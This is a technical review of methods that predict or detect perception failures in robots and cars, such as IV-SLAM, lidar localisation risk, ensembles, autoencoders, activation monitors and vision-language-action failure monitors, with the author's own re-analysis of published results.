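Visual SLAM, short for simultaneous localisation and mapping, builds a map from camera images while tracking the camera's position in it. The software picks out small, distinctive image features, such as the corner of a poster, and matches them between frames. Each matched feature corresponds to a point in the 3D map. Given an estimate of the camera's position, the software can calculate where that point should appear in the image. The gap between the calculated position ẑ and the observed position z is the reprojection error, ε = z − ẑ. The software then adjusts the camera positions and map points to minimise

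Σ L(εᵀΣ⁻¹ε)

The term in brackets is the squared error x, scaled by the expected measurement noise Σ, and the loss function L determines how heavily large errors count.

SLAM systems usually apply the same loss function to every feature, treating them all as equally reliable. But a sharp corner is easy to locate precisely, while a speck of asphalt looks like thousands of others. The robot's own shadow is worse, because its edges are crisp and easy to track but move with the robot. Most systems discard matches that clearly disagree with the rest, which works best when most matches are good. If most of the features lie on the shadow, the system may discard the good ones as outliers.

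In *IV-SLAM*, Rabiee and Biswas (2020) trained a network to predict reprojection error from an image. The network outputs a cost map that gives each pixel a value between 0 (reliable) and 1 (unreliable). To make the training labels, they ran ORB-SLAM, a widely used visual SLAM system, on recorded images and calculated the reprojection errors of the matched features. They then used a Gaussian process to estimate the values between features, and ignored regions where these estimates were too uncertain during training.

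The errors are meaningful only if the estimated camera position is about right, since a wrong position can make good features look bad. The robot therefore also carried a lidar, and the team excluded every frame in which the visual position differed too much from one calculated by lidar SLAM. A rough lidar position is enough because it is used only to choose which frames to keep, not to calculate the errors. However, this removes the frames where ORB-SLAM's tracking had gone wrong, so the network has to extrapolate to those failures after learning what causes errors from frames where tracking worked.

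IV-SLAM uses the cost map in two ways. It divides the image into cells and takes fewer features from cells with a high total cost. It also gives each feature its own loss function, with a threshold θ beyond which errors count for less:

θ = θ_max (1 − c)/(1 + c)

Rabiee and Biswas set θ_max to 7.82. If the noise model is right, 95% of squared errors from a stereo camera pair should fall below this value.

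Their printed loss function appears to contain a mistake. It is x below the threshold and 2θ(√x − θ/2) above it, but x is already a squared error, so the two parts do not meet. At θ = 7.82 the loss would drop suddenly from 7.82 to about −17. A standard form that fits their choice of θ_max is

L(x) = x for x < θ, and L(x) = 2√(θx) − θ otherwise.

The slope of this function is a feature's weight in the position estimate. This weight is 1 below the threshold and √(θ/x) above it.

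| Predicted cost c | Threshold θ | Weight at x = 1 | Weight at x = 9 | Weight at x = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.82 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.61 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature with a cost of 0.5 therefore keeps its full weight as long as its error is small. The cost matters when the feature disagrees with the current estimate, because other features can then outweigh it more easily. Only a cost of 1 removes a feature's influence completely, so IV-SLAM also limits the number of features from suspect regions. Otherwise, a large group of moderately unreliable features could agree with one another and skew the position estimate despite the loss function.

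### Results for IV-SLAM

Rabiee and Biswas ran ORB-SLAM with and without the network on the same data. A Jackal robot recorded the campus data over a week, covering more than 7 kilometres indoors and outdoors. The simulated data came from a car that drove more than 60 kilometres, including on wet and snowy roads. They also used two public benchmarks, KITTI (recorded from a car) and EuRoC (recorded from a small drone).

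| Data | Translation error, IV-SLAM | Translation error, ORB-SLAM | Distance between tracking failures, IV-SLAM | Distance between tracking failures, ORB-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.77% | 0.77% | No failures | No failures |
| EuRoC | 4.74% | 5.64% | One failure | One failure |
| Campus recordings | 5.85% | 9.20% | 621 m | 357 m |
| Simulation | 12.25% | 18.20% | 450 m | 313 m |

The near tie on KITTI is unsurprising, because ORB-SLAM never lost track there and the predictor had few bad features to find. Most of the improvement on EuRoC came from one difficult sequence, where the error fell from 14.86% to 7.85%. Without that sequence, the average error is 4.43% for IV-SLAM and 4.72% for ORB-SLAM. IV-SLAM was more accurate on six of the eleven sequences, less accurate on four and tied on one.

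The improvements were much larger on the campus data, with 74% more distance between failures and 36% less translation error, but there were few failures. Even if all 7 kilometres had been used for testing, the average distances between failures would imply about 11 failures for IV-SLAM and 20 for ORB-SLAM, and these are upper estimates because some of the data was used for training. If both systems were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. IV-SLAM also failed less often in simulation, where there were far more failures, up to about 130 for IV-SLAM and 190 for ORB-SLAM.

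The error comparison, if anything, slightly disadvantages IV-SLAM. The team could measure translation error only while a system was tracking, and ORB-SLAM lost track more often, so its average excludes more of the difficult stretches.

On two simulated drives, IV-SLAM lost track more often than ORB-SLAM. Rabiee and Biswas attribute this to fast turns, when consecutive frames share few features. IV-SLAM rejected unreliable features, such as those on nearby asphalt, and could not find enough replacements. ORB-SLAM kept these features and continued tracking, but with large errors.

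For a robot, ORB-SLAM's behaviour on those turns may be the more dangerous of the two. A system that has lost track can detect that it has too few matches, and the robot can stop. If the system instead keeps producing wrong positions, there is no such sign, and the robot may drive into a wall while its map shows an open corridor. Distance between tracking failures does not account for these wrong positions. However, stopping in the middle of a fast turn is not always safe. The car in these tests was only following recorded paths, and no robot steered by IV-SLAM's estimates in any of the four comparisons.

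### When the reference is wrong or the software changes

When a better sensor supplies the labels, its own errors carry over into them. If δ is the error of the main system and δ′ is the error of the supervising one, their disagreement is δ − δ′ rather than δ. The supervisor's errors do little harm if they are small and independent of the main system's. For example, if the typical error is 10 centimetres for the cameras and 3 centimetres for the supervisor, the typical disagreement is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4 centimetres.

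Errors that both sensors share are much worse because comparing the sensors doesn't reveal them. If the hypothetical delivery robot approaches a glass door and its cameras and infrared sensor both measure the wall behind the glass, they agree, and the labelling procedure marks the dangerous patch as correct. More data from the same sensors would only make the predictor more confident that the glass is safe. Fixing this requires a sensor that fails in different ways, such as sonar, or a record of the times the robot hit the door.

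Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor training data only when there was little sun. The training data therefore leaves out the bright conditions in which glare is probably most common, even though glare and reflections formed one of the two main groups of predicted failures. They chose the Kinect for its price and say that a 3D lidar would be ideal.

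A predictor also goes out of date when engineers change the perception software. One trained on JPP-C would still predict a missed obstacle at the plain wall after a switch to ELAS, which handles that wall correctly, and it could miss errors that only ELAS makes. Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge that every perception update requires retraining. They consider it reasonable to assume that small updates would leave the pattern of errors mostly unchanged, so a short round of further training would be enough.

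Automatic labels make retraining less work. If engineers keep the raw camera and Kinect recordings, they can run the new software on the old images and generate new labels without driving the robot again. They still need to retrain before releasing the update.

### Predicting when lidar will lose its position

Lidar SLAM was IV-SLAM's reference, but lidar localisation fails in some places too. It usually works by aligning each new scan with an earlier scan or a map. *SuperLoc* (2024) gives a common form of the alignment error:

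E = Σ ((R pᵢ + t − qᵢ) · nᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is a point in the new scan and qᵢ is its match on a surface in the earlier one. The vector nᵢ points straight out of that surface, and the software searches for the rotation R and shift t that minimize E.

This can fail in a long, plain corridor. The walls, floor and ceiling all run parallel to the corridor's length, so every nᵢ is perpendicular to it. Sliding the scan along the corridor doesn't change any term in the sum, so E is the same at every position, and the software may choose the wrong one even though the alignment looks perfect.

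This failure is predictable because the surface directions are available before alignment begins. *SuperLoc* uses them to calculate how well a scan constrains each direction of motion. Where the constraint is weak, it adds position estimates from outside the scan. *SuperLoc* calculates risk from this geometry, although *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) describes it as a neural risk predictor.

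Learned predictors also draw on the results of past alignments. According to *CorAl* (2022), Nobili and colleagues (2018) predicted the risk before alignment from how much the two scans overlap and how well their surfaces constrain the answer. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) lists the second input as the intensity of the returning laser light instead, and identifies the model as a support vector machine. *CorAl* notes that the evaluation covered structured scenes with flat surfaces, so it is weak evidence for forests or rubble. Later work used neural networks. OverlapNet estimates the overlap between two scans, and a learned estimator like that of Nubert and colleagues (2022) scores how poorly a scan constrains the robot's position.

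*CorAl* checks the alignment afterwards, so it detects failures rather than predicting them. It can learn from the robot's own odometry, the robot's running estimate of how far it has moved, so it also doesn't need human labels. Checking afterwards makes it possible to use the actual result, but by then the robot may already have a wrong position. *Reliable-loc* (2024) warns that measures such as overlap and average distance between matched points are sensitive to how densely the lidar samples the scene. A distant wall with few points might therefore look badly aligned when it is not.

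The choice between a failure label and an error distribution also arises with lidar. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* separates methods that output a risk score from those that estimate a covariance, which describes the likely error in each direction and how those errors are related. In the plain corridor, a covariance could show an uncertainty of 3 metres lengthwise but only 3 centimetres from side to side. A robot with that estimate could keep driving down the middle of the corridor until it reached a doorway it could use to correct its lengthwise position. With only a high risk score, it might stop, even though its estimated distance from the walls was accurate to within centimetres.

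## Warning signs inside the perception system

The forest drone's predictor and IVOA evaluated the sensor data and treated the perception system as a black box. When the perception system is itself a neural network, engineers can also look for signs of trouble inside it. They can measure how much the output varies across slightly different versions of the network, or examine the values it computes before the final output. A separate network, called an autoencoder, provides a related signal by measuring how unfamiliar the input is.

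### Disagreement between networks

To build an ensemble, engineers train the same network several times from different random starting values, then run every copy on each input. If M copies estimate the depth of a pixel as d₁ to d_M, with average d̄, the variance of the combined estimate is

σ² = (1/M) Σ (dₘ − d̄)² + s²

The first term is the spread of the copies' estimates. The second is a fixed allowance for the error that remains even when the copies agree. Engineers tune this allowance on examples with known depth. Suppose three copies estimate the distance to a wall as 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 metres. The spread alone gives a σ of 0.16 metres, and if errors follow a bell curve, the chance of an error above 1 metre is about one in a billion. With s at 0.6 metres, σ is 0.62 metres and the chance is 11%.

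An ensemble of M networks takes about M times as much computing and memory as one network. It also misses the mistakes that all the copies make. If the wall is really 6 metres away, the three copies above agree but are badly wrong. This can easily happen because they share a design and learned from the same data.

Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. During training, the software randomly switches off some of the network's units, which helps to prevent overfitting. All units are usually active after training, but here the software keeps switching some off and processes each input several times. The spread of the outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. IVOA used this method to estimate the uncertainty of its own predictions.

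Dropout needs only one round of training, but the running time still grows with the number of passes. The network must also contain dropout layers, and adding them to a trained network means retraining it. Rabiee and Biswas point out that dropout gives every thinned version equal weight, whereas full Bayesian averaging would give more weight to versions that fit the data better. The versions also share most of their weights, so they may be even more prone than an ensemble to making the same mistake.

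### A comparison on learned stereo depth

Rabiee and Biswas compared both methods with a separate failure predictor, trained on recorded depth errors as in their earlier work. The perception system was GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from a pair of cameras. They ran the test in a driving simulator, which provides the true depth of every pixel. They counted a pixel as a failure if its estimated depth was wrong by more than 1 metre.

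The team trained all the models on drives through a simulated city, then tested them on new drives in the same city and weather, and then in a residential neighbourhood that was not in the training data. The ensemble had three networks, and dropout used three passes. Each also ran uncalibrated, without the tuned allowance s².

Of the published measures, the F1 score and negative log-likelihood matter most here. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. Negative log-likelihood measures how well the predicted distribution of errors fits the actual errors, and lower values mean a better fit.

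| Method | F1, city | F1, neighbourhood | Negative log-likelihood, city | Negative log-likelihood, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.87 | −0.81 |
| Ensemble | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.82 | −0.77 |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 0.67 | −0.79 | −0.75 |
| Ensemble, uncalibrated | 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.62 | −0.53 |
| Dropout, uncalibrated | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.62 | −0.53 |

The separate predictor fitted the error distribution best in both places, as Rabiee and Biswas had trained it to do, but the calibrated ensemble had the higher F1 score in both. The scale of the likelihood values is puzzling, because if the separate predictor used the three-bar histogram from the 2023 theory, with a middle bar from −1 to 1 metre, its density could not exceed 0.5 per metre and its score could not fall below 0.69. The values are therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how far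 apart they are.

The precision and recall figures are also easy to misread, because they do not seem to describe failures alone. Uncalibrated dropout flagged almost no pixels, yet its listed recall in the city is 0.50 and its precision is 0.99. For a single class, those figures would give an F1 score of 0.66, but the listed score is 0.49. The three numbers would all make sense if Rabiee and Biswas averaged each measure over two classes, failed pixels and correct pixels. A method that flags almost nothing recognises nearly 100% of the correct pixels and nearly 0% of the failures, so its average recall is about 50%.

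On that reading, about 2.5% of the pixels failed in the city and 4.7% in the neighbourhood. The averages then also give the figures for failures alone. The results below reproduce the published F1 scores to within 0.001.

| Place and method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, separate predictor | 80% | 5% | 27% |
| City, ensemble | 74% | 4% | 34% |
| City, dropout | 67% | 7% | 19% |
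| Neighbourhood, separate predictor | 74% | 11% | 25% |
| Neighbourhood, ensemble | 72% | 6% | 36% |
| Neighbourhood, dropout | 72% | 9% | 28% |

The separate predictor found slightly more failures than the ensemble but raised more false alarms, and its false positive rate doubled in the unfamiliar neighbourhood. This may be because the model learns which sights go with errors, and new streets contain new sights. Rabiee and Biswas also tried an ensemble of three separate predictors there, but it hardly changed the result. These figures use one alarm threshold per method, and a stricter threshold for the separate predictor would have raised its precision but lowered its recall.

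The separate predictor took 17 milliseconds per image and used 17 megabytes of graphics memory, compared with 245 milliseconds and 222 megabytes for either alternative. But the 245 milliseconds presumably include the depth estimate, which a robot with a separate predictor still has to compute. If each of the three passes takes about 82 milliseconds, one pass plus the predictor takes about 98, so the whole system would run about 2.5 times faster rather than 15 times.

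Daftry and colleagues concluded in 2016 that reading the camera image works better than reading the depth system's own confidence. The stereo results don't support this as a general rule, because a calibrated ensemble did about as well as the separate predictor, and arguably better in new surroundings.

Calibration mattered in the stereo test, where the same calculation gives the ensemble a recall in the city of only 15% before tuning and 74% after. But this kind of calibration would not have changed the 2016 curves, which depended entirely on the order of the images. Adding the same s² to every pixel moves more pixels above the alarm threshold without changing which ones look most uncertain. The drone's variance must have ranked the images less well, either because it was a poorer signal than an ensemble's disagreement or because the image-based predictor had learned from labelled failures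 and the variance had not.

### Reconstruction error and unfamiliar hallways

An autoencoder squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from that list. Because the list is too short to hold every detail, the network has to learn regularities of its training images, such as where the floor usually meets the wall. It tends to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. For an image x with n pixels and its reconstruction x̂, the error is

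e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Engineers set a limit using the autoencoder's reconstruction errors on familiar images, and the robot treats any image with an error above that limit as novel. This check requires one pass through a network that can be small. The autoencoder takes no input from the perception system, so its score would be the same for a good depth network and a terrible one.

Reconstruction error can't flag perception failures in familiar scenes, such as at the glass door that the hypothetical delivery robot passes every day. It can also miss small objects, because e is the squared error averaged over the image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the autoencoder fails to rebuild a thin pole that covers 1% of the image, with an error of 0.5 at each of those pixels. The pole adds 0.0025 to e. A slight change in lighting that causes an error of 0.1 at every pixel adds 0.01, four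 times as much, though only the pole could damage the robot.

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, put an autoencoder on a small robot car that drove through hallways. A neural network predicted from the camera image whether a planned movement would end in a collision. This let the car drive faster than it could with a planner that relies only on the part of the map already seen. When the autoencoder classified an image as novel, the car switched from the collision network to that more cautious planner, so it slowed down in unfamiliar hallways.

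In familiar types of environment, the car drove 50% faster than with the cautious planner alone. The collision network made the extra speed possible, and the autoencoder limited the network's use to places like those in the training data. Richter and Roy chose an autoencoder because they doubted that ensembles and dropout would accurately estimate uncertainty with a reasonable amount of computation for images very different from the training data.

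In *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter describes how the same arrangement lets a robot start with no training. At first every place is novel, so the robot drives cautiously everywhere and labels its own images. After training on those images, it can drive faster in similar places. The robot loses some time to a false novelty alarm, but it also gains an image for the next round of training.

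The same reasoning applies outdoors, where a robot has to judge which ground it can drive on. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) proposes anomaly detection because binary classifiers tend to be overconfident about terrain unlike their training data. The detector can learn from the robot's own driving, without human labels.

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, objected that unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. The paper lanterns in the delivery robot's corridor, for example, were unfamiliar but harmless. A car that slows down for every harmless change loses much of the speed that the collision network was meant to allow.

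Their alternative replaces the unfamiliar image with a range of familiar images it might correspond to and runs the collision network on each. If the unfamiliar part is a paper lantern, the substitutes may differ in what hangs from the ceiling, but the network predicts the same outcome for all of them, so the uncertainty stays low. If it is an object on the floor, some substitutes may show a clear path and others an obstacle, so the predictions differ and the uncertainty rises. In tests with four kinds of network, on simulated and real data, this improved the balance between driving without help and avoiding crashes.

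The method still depends on finding suitable substitutes. If there is a strange object on the floor and every similar familiar image shows an empty floor, the predictions will agree on the wrong answer. Chen, Yoon and Shao take a related approach in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, using what the prediction network has learned to judge whether an input is novel.

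### Patterns in the hidden layers

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and the values its units produce along the way are called activations. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to larger structures. Reading the activations takes very little extra computing because the network produces them anyway, but it requires access to the network's internals, which a company that buys its perception software may not have.

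*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a simple monitor of this kind for classifiers. Many networks use units that output either zero or a positive number, so the monitor records only whether each unit in a layer close to the output is off or on. Outputs of 0.7, 0, 1.2 and 0 become the pattern 1010. After training, the monitor stores the patterns of all training images the network classified correctly. During use, it flags a decision as less reliable if the pattern does not match a stored one.

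Exact matching would cause many false alarms, since 40 units have about a trillion possible patterns. The monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few positions. With 40 units and a tolerance of two, each stored pattern covers 821 patterns. Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms but leaves more errors undetected. At any tolerance, the monitor detects novelty in features instead of pixels, and it misses any mistake that produces a familiar pattern.

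The alternative is to train on failures. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Semantic Image Segmentation*, did this for a network that labels each pixel of a street image as car, road, pedestrian and so on. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, gives the full procedure. The segmentation network has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into labels. Kuhn trained it on about 16,000 images from German cities, ran it on another 16,000, and compared its labels with the correct ones to map the right and wrong pixels in each image. He then trained a second decoder, attached to the same encoder, to predict these maps.

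The two stages use separate halves of the images because a network makes fewer mistakes on images it has trained on, so its errors on the second half are more realistic. This leaves the segmentation network with only half of the data to learn from, but it still labelled 94% of the test pixels correctly.

Kuhn compared the second decoder with an ensemble of five networks and with ten dropout passes. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all alarm thresholds. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.06 here, the share of pixels that are wrong.

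| Pixels | Dropout | Ensemble | Second decoder | Second decoder + ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 0.373 | 0.408 | 0.440 | 0.479 |
| Car | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.452 | 0.497 |
| Bicycle | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.516 | 0.545 |
| Pedestrian | 0.576 | 0.637 | 0.553 | 0.608 |

The second decoder beat the other methods slightly overall and clearly on cars, but it was the worst on pedestrians, where the ensemble was best. Averaging its score with the ensemble's gave the best overall result. Zhang and colleagues had found the same in 2014 when they combined ALERT with the vision systems' own confidence.

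The combination probably works because the two methods catch different errors. In Kuhn's example images, dropout mainly highlighted the borders between objects, where small changes to the network move the edge. The second decoder was better at finding whole patches with the wrong label, such as a pedestrian's head or a stretch of pavement. All five networks in an ensemble may agree on the wrong label for such a patch. The second decoder can recognise the mistake from past errors, but only if its training data included that kind of error.

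The second decoder adds only part of one pass to the running time, while the ensemble takes five passes and dropout takes ten. Combining the ensemble and the decoder takes as long as running both, so a car with time for only the decoder does not get the best result, particularly for pedestrians.

Kuhn also extrapolated from sequences of predicted error maps to forecast segmentation errors up to 0.5 seconds ahead. A car at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time, so the warning gives it time to begin braking but not to stop. Extrapolation also works only for errors that have already begun to appear, so it cannot predict an error involving a cyclist who is still hidden behind a van. All of these tests used stored images, and no car acted on the predictions.

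### Objects that a detector misses

Segmentation labels every pixel, but many cars also use an object detector, which draws boxes around vehicles and people. Its most dangerous error is missing an object entirely. The detector reports a confidence score only for the boxes it draws, so a missed pedestrian produces no low score that could trigger a warning.

Researchers have to decide what counts as a failure when they train such a monitor. Earlier monitors for camera-based detectors learned to predict mean average precision, a standard score that averages accuracy over object classes. *LFA* (2026) trains its monitor on a yes-or-no label instead, because the average can hide a single missed object. The software pairs each real object's box with a predicted box of the same class if the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. If any real object is left unpaired,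 the image counts as an error.

In *TRIM* (2026), Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati built a similar monitor for CenterPoint, which detects objects in lidar scans. They looked only at a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, and counted a scan as a failure if any object in the corridor had no CenterPoint box of the right class within 3 metres. By this definition, 15% of the test scans were failures.

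TRIM works in three steps:

1. For each of 640 channels (sets of activations that respond to the same feature across the scene), compute the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. This reduces each scan to 3,200 numbers.
2. Collect these numbers for the last four scans, which span 1.5 seconds.
3. Feed them to a small network, trained on labelled failures, that outputs the probability of a missed object.

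The first step takes less than a millisecond on a graphics processor, and the last takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The summary discards all position information, so the monitor can warn that CenterPoint has probably missed something but not where.

Yatbaz and colleagues measured how often a scan with a missed object gets a higher score than a scan without one. With random scores, this happens 50% of the time. TRIM's best version, which uses only early and middle layers, reached 70.4%. A version that used one scan at a time reached 68.6%, so the scan history helped only a little.

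CenterPoint's own confidence did worse than chance, at 43.6%. Yatbaz and colleagues used the highest confidence in each scan as the measure, and they suggest that busy scenes explain the result. A street with 20 cars gives the detector more chances to miss a car, but also more chances to detect one with high confidence. This supports the 2016 view that a system's own confidence can be a poor guide. However, activations also come from inside the system, and they carried some information that the confidence did not.

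A score of 70% leads to many false alarms. The precision figures below follow from the published rates and the 15% share of failures.

| Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

To catch 95% of the failures, the monitor has to flag three-quarters of the failure-free scans. A flagged scan then has an 18% chance of containing a missed object, compared with 15% for all scans. A car could hardly brake on such a weak signal, though it might use it to choose recordings for engineers to inspect. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a supporting signal that needs little computation, not as a safety guarantee.

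They also trained versions to predict misses in later scans. These scored 69.7% at half a second ahead and 66.8% at 2.5 seconds, compared with 69.2% for the present scan in the same set-up. Much of this apparent lead time may come from misses that last. If CenterPoint is missing a parked car now, it will probably still be missing it half a second later, so a monitor that only recognises present misses would also score well on future ones. To measure real lead time, researchers would have to test only on scans where the detector has not yet missed anything. The data came from recorded drives, so no alarm affected a moving car.

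### Monitors for vision-language-action models

Some newer robots have no separate perception system to monitor. They use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "stack the plates" and directly outputs movements, usually in chunks of several actions. The monitor has no depth map or list of objects to check, so it has to predict whether the task will fail.

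*VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure for this. It combines two signals, the first of which is the distance between the activations h in the model's last layer and those from its training data:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training activations and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. For a single activation with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 has a distance of 4. The second signal compares successive plans, which are overlapping chunks of actions. If two plans give different actions for the same moment, the robot may be behaving erratically. Both signals take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations and the actions. They would miss a failure that happens while the robot follows a steady plan in a familiar scene, for instance when a plate slips.

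ReAP, by Liu and colleagues, learns from failures. It runs outside the model and takes the camera images and proposed actions as input. Its first part learns a risk score from whole runs, without anyone marking when things went wrong. Every frame of a successful run gets a target of 0. In a failed run of T frames, frame t gets t/(T − 1), so the target rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The second part predicts how the first part's internal description of the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed actions, then scores that prediction for risk. ReAP raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold.

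The proposed actions improved the second part's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. A version trained without actions reached only 60%.

They also compared ReAP with SAFE, a classifier by Gu and colleagues (2025) that reads the model's internal activations. The table gives balanced accuracy for the simpler of SAFE's two versions.

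| Test | SAFE (activations) | ReAP (images and actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 69% | 77% |
| Simulation, π₀ | 87% | 87% |
| Simulation, π₀.₅ | 67% | 79% |
| Simulation, Fast-WAM | 56% | 78% |
| Real arm, folding cloth | 69% | 71% |
| Real arm, stacking plates | 89% | 90% |
| Real arm, picking up cubes | 68% | 80% |

ReAP was more accurate in every test except the one with π₀, where SAFE was ahead by less than half a percentage point. SAFE also did slightly better at folding cloth on a measure that rewards early alarms as well as accuracy. A large model's activations may mostly reflect what the task looks like. When Liu and colleagues plotted OpenVLA's activations in two dimensions, successful and failed runs overlapped heavily, while ReAP's learned features separated them better. SAFE is faster, though, adding almost nothing to the 67 milliseconds that π₀.₅ takes to propose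 actions. ReAP's first part takes about 10 milliseconds, and its second part adds about 14.

In the simulated tests, ReAP's first alarm in a failed run came on average between 31% and 59% of the way through, counting a missed failure as 100%. These averages are a poor measure of lead time because they compare the alarm with the end of the run, not with the moment when the robot could no longer recover. If failed runs last longer than successful ones, the rising training target may also let a model score well partly by recognising scenes that occur late in a run, much like the clock that beat FIPER. On the real arms, ReAP ran live, but the team only recorded its alarms and let the robot continue.

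ReAP, SAFE and *VLA-FAIL* are monitors for robot arms, and these results do not show how well they would work on a robot that drives or flies. Predicting the consequences of a proposed action should carry over in principle, since Richter and Roy's car similarly estimated whether a planned movement would end in a collision. But an arm usually works in front of fixed cameras and repeats the same few tasks, while a moving robot's view changes constantly and a run may cover kilometres.

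*LG-VLN* (2026), a system for robots that navigate by spoken or written instructions, uses a much simpler check. The check detects a lasting lack of progress, such as driving forward without moving, returning to the same spot, or turning repeatedly. A single failed movement does not trigger it, because brief map errors and isolated bumps are common and often harmless. It can free a robot that keeps pushing against an obstacle it has mistaken for open floor, but it cannot prevent the first collision.

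## Using past failures to choose a route

The monitors described so far assess what the robot is sensing now. A robot that travels the same streets or corridors every day can also record where its perception failed, and avoid those places or request help before reaching them.

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys several early uses of such a memory. One method stored how well a robot could localise along a route that a person had shown it to repeat, but it needed several demonstrations. Dequaire and colleagues later predicted localisation performance from the route's appearance after a single demonstration. Hawke and colleagues instead used past mistakes to correct a pedestrian detector. After a trip, their software filtered out false detections, then retrained the detector on them before the next trip through the same place.

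### A performance record for each place

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Gurău, Tong and Posner (2016) used past mistakes to decide where a car should drive itself. Their software recorded how well a pedestrian detector performed at each place along a route. The car would offer to drive autonomously where the detector had performed well and ask a person to drive elsewhere. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) extended the tests to a second detector.

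The record counts a correctly detected pedestrian as a success, and a false detection or a missed pedestrian as a failure. The detector's true success rate at the place, θ, is unknown, so the record stores a probability distribution over its possible values. Before any observations, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *k* successes in *n* observations, the distribution is

θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

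The more observations there are, the narrower this distribution becomes. Engineers then choose the lowest acceptable success rate, τ, and two penalties: L_offer for offering autonomy when the detector is not good enough, and L_deny for denying it when the detector is fine. The car offers autonomy if

P(θ ≤ τ) · L_offer < P(θ > τ) · L_deny

Suppose the detector has had seven successes and three failures at a junction, and τ is 0.6. The distribution is Beta(8, 4), which gives a 30% chance that the true success rate is below 0.6. With both penalties set to 1, the expected penalty is 0.30 for offering autonomy and 0.70 for denying it, so the car offers autonomy. If the penalty for a wrong offer is raised to 3, the expected penalty for offering rises to 0.89 and the car asks for a driver. At a place with no observations, the chance that the success rate is below 0.6 is 60%, so the car asks for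 a driver even with equal penalties.

Gurău and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which past observations to count. The place-only record includes every observation made within a set GPS distance of the car. The appearance-matched record includes only past images that the car's navigation software can match to the current camera image, so a night drive relies mainly on earlier night drives.

The place-only record can predict failures before the trip begins, which gives the driver time to prepare. Gurău and colleagues cite research in which drivers took up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to steady the car. The appearance-matched record needs the current image, so it gives almost no warning.

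### Results on 60 km of driving

The test data came from one route in Milton Keynes, England, which a car drove eight times in six months, covering 60 kilometres in total and collecting about 70,000 images. As in IVOA, the ground-truth labels came from a better sensor, here through a pedestrian detector running on laser scans. The detector's output agreed well with human labels on a set of 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians, though it missed some people. Each drive served in turn as the test, with the other seven as the memory, so the "past" usually included drives from later dates.

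The table gives the results for τ = 0.6 and equal penalties. The first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is the share of offers that were wrong.

| Detector and record | Autonomy wrongly denied | Autonomy wrongly offered | Autonomy offered | Share of offers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, place only | 51.4% | 1.4% | 6.6% | 21% |
| Support vector machine, appearance-matched | 27.7% | 12.4% | 41.3% | 30% |
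| Neural network, place only | 39.7% | 6.9% | 16.6% | 41% |
| Neural network, appearance-matched | 30.7% | 14.1% | 32.7% | 43% |

With the place-only record, the car made few wrong offers mainly because it made few offers. Judging the records fairly requires knowing how often the detectors failed overall. The wrong denials and correct offers together are the images without any detection error, which make up 57% of images for the support vector machine and 49% for the neural network. A car that always drove itself would therefore have been wrong on 43% and 51% of the images. With the appearance-matched record, 30% and 43% of the offers were wrong, which is better but not by much.

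Total mistakes followed a similar pattern. With the support vector machine, the appearance-matched record was wrong on 40% of images, compared with 43% for always offering autonomy. With the neural network, it was wrong on 45%, compared with 49% for always denying autonomy. The place-only record with the support vector machine was wrong on 53%, so at this setting it did worse than no record. The gain was larger in the 2016 version, where the appearance-matched record with τ at 0.5 was wrong on 33% of images, compared with 48% for always denying autonomy.

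For the support vector machine with the appearance-matched record, tripling the penalty for a wrong offer halved the wrong offers, from 12.4% to 6.2% of images. Most of the reduction came from offering autonomy less often, on 24% of the route instead of 41%, and 26% of the car's offers were still wrong.

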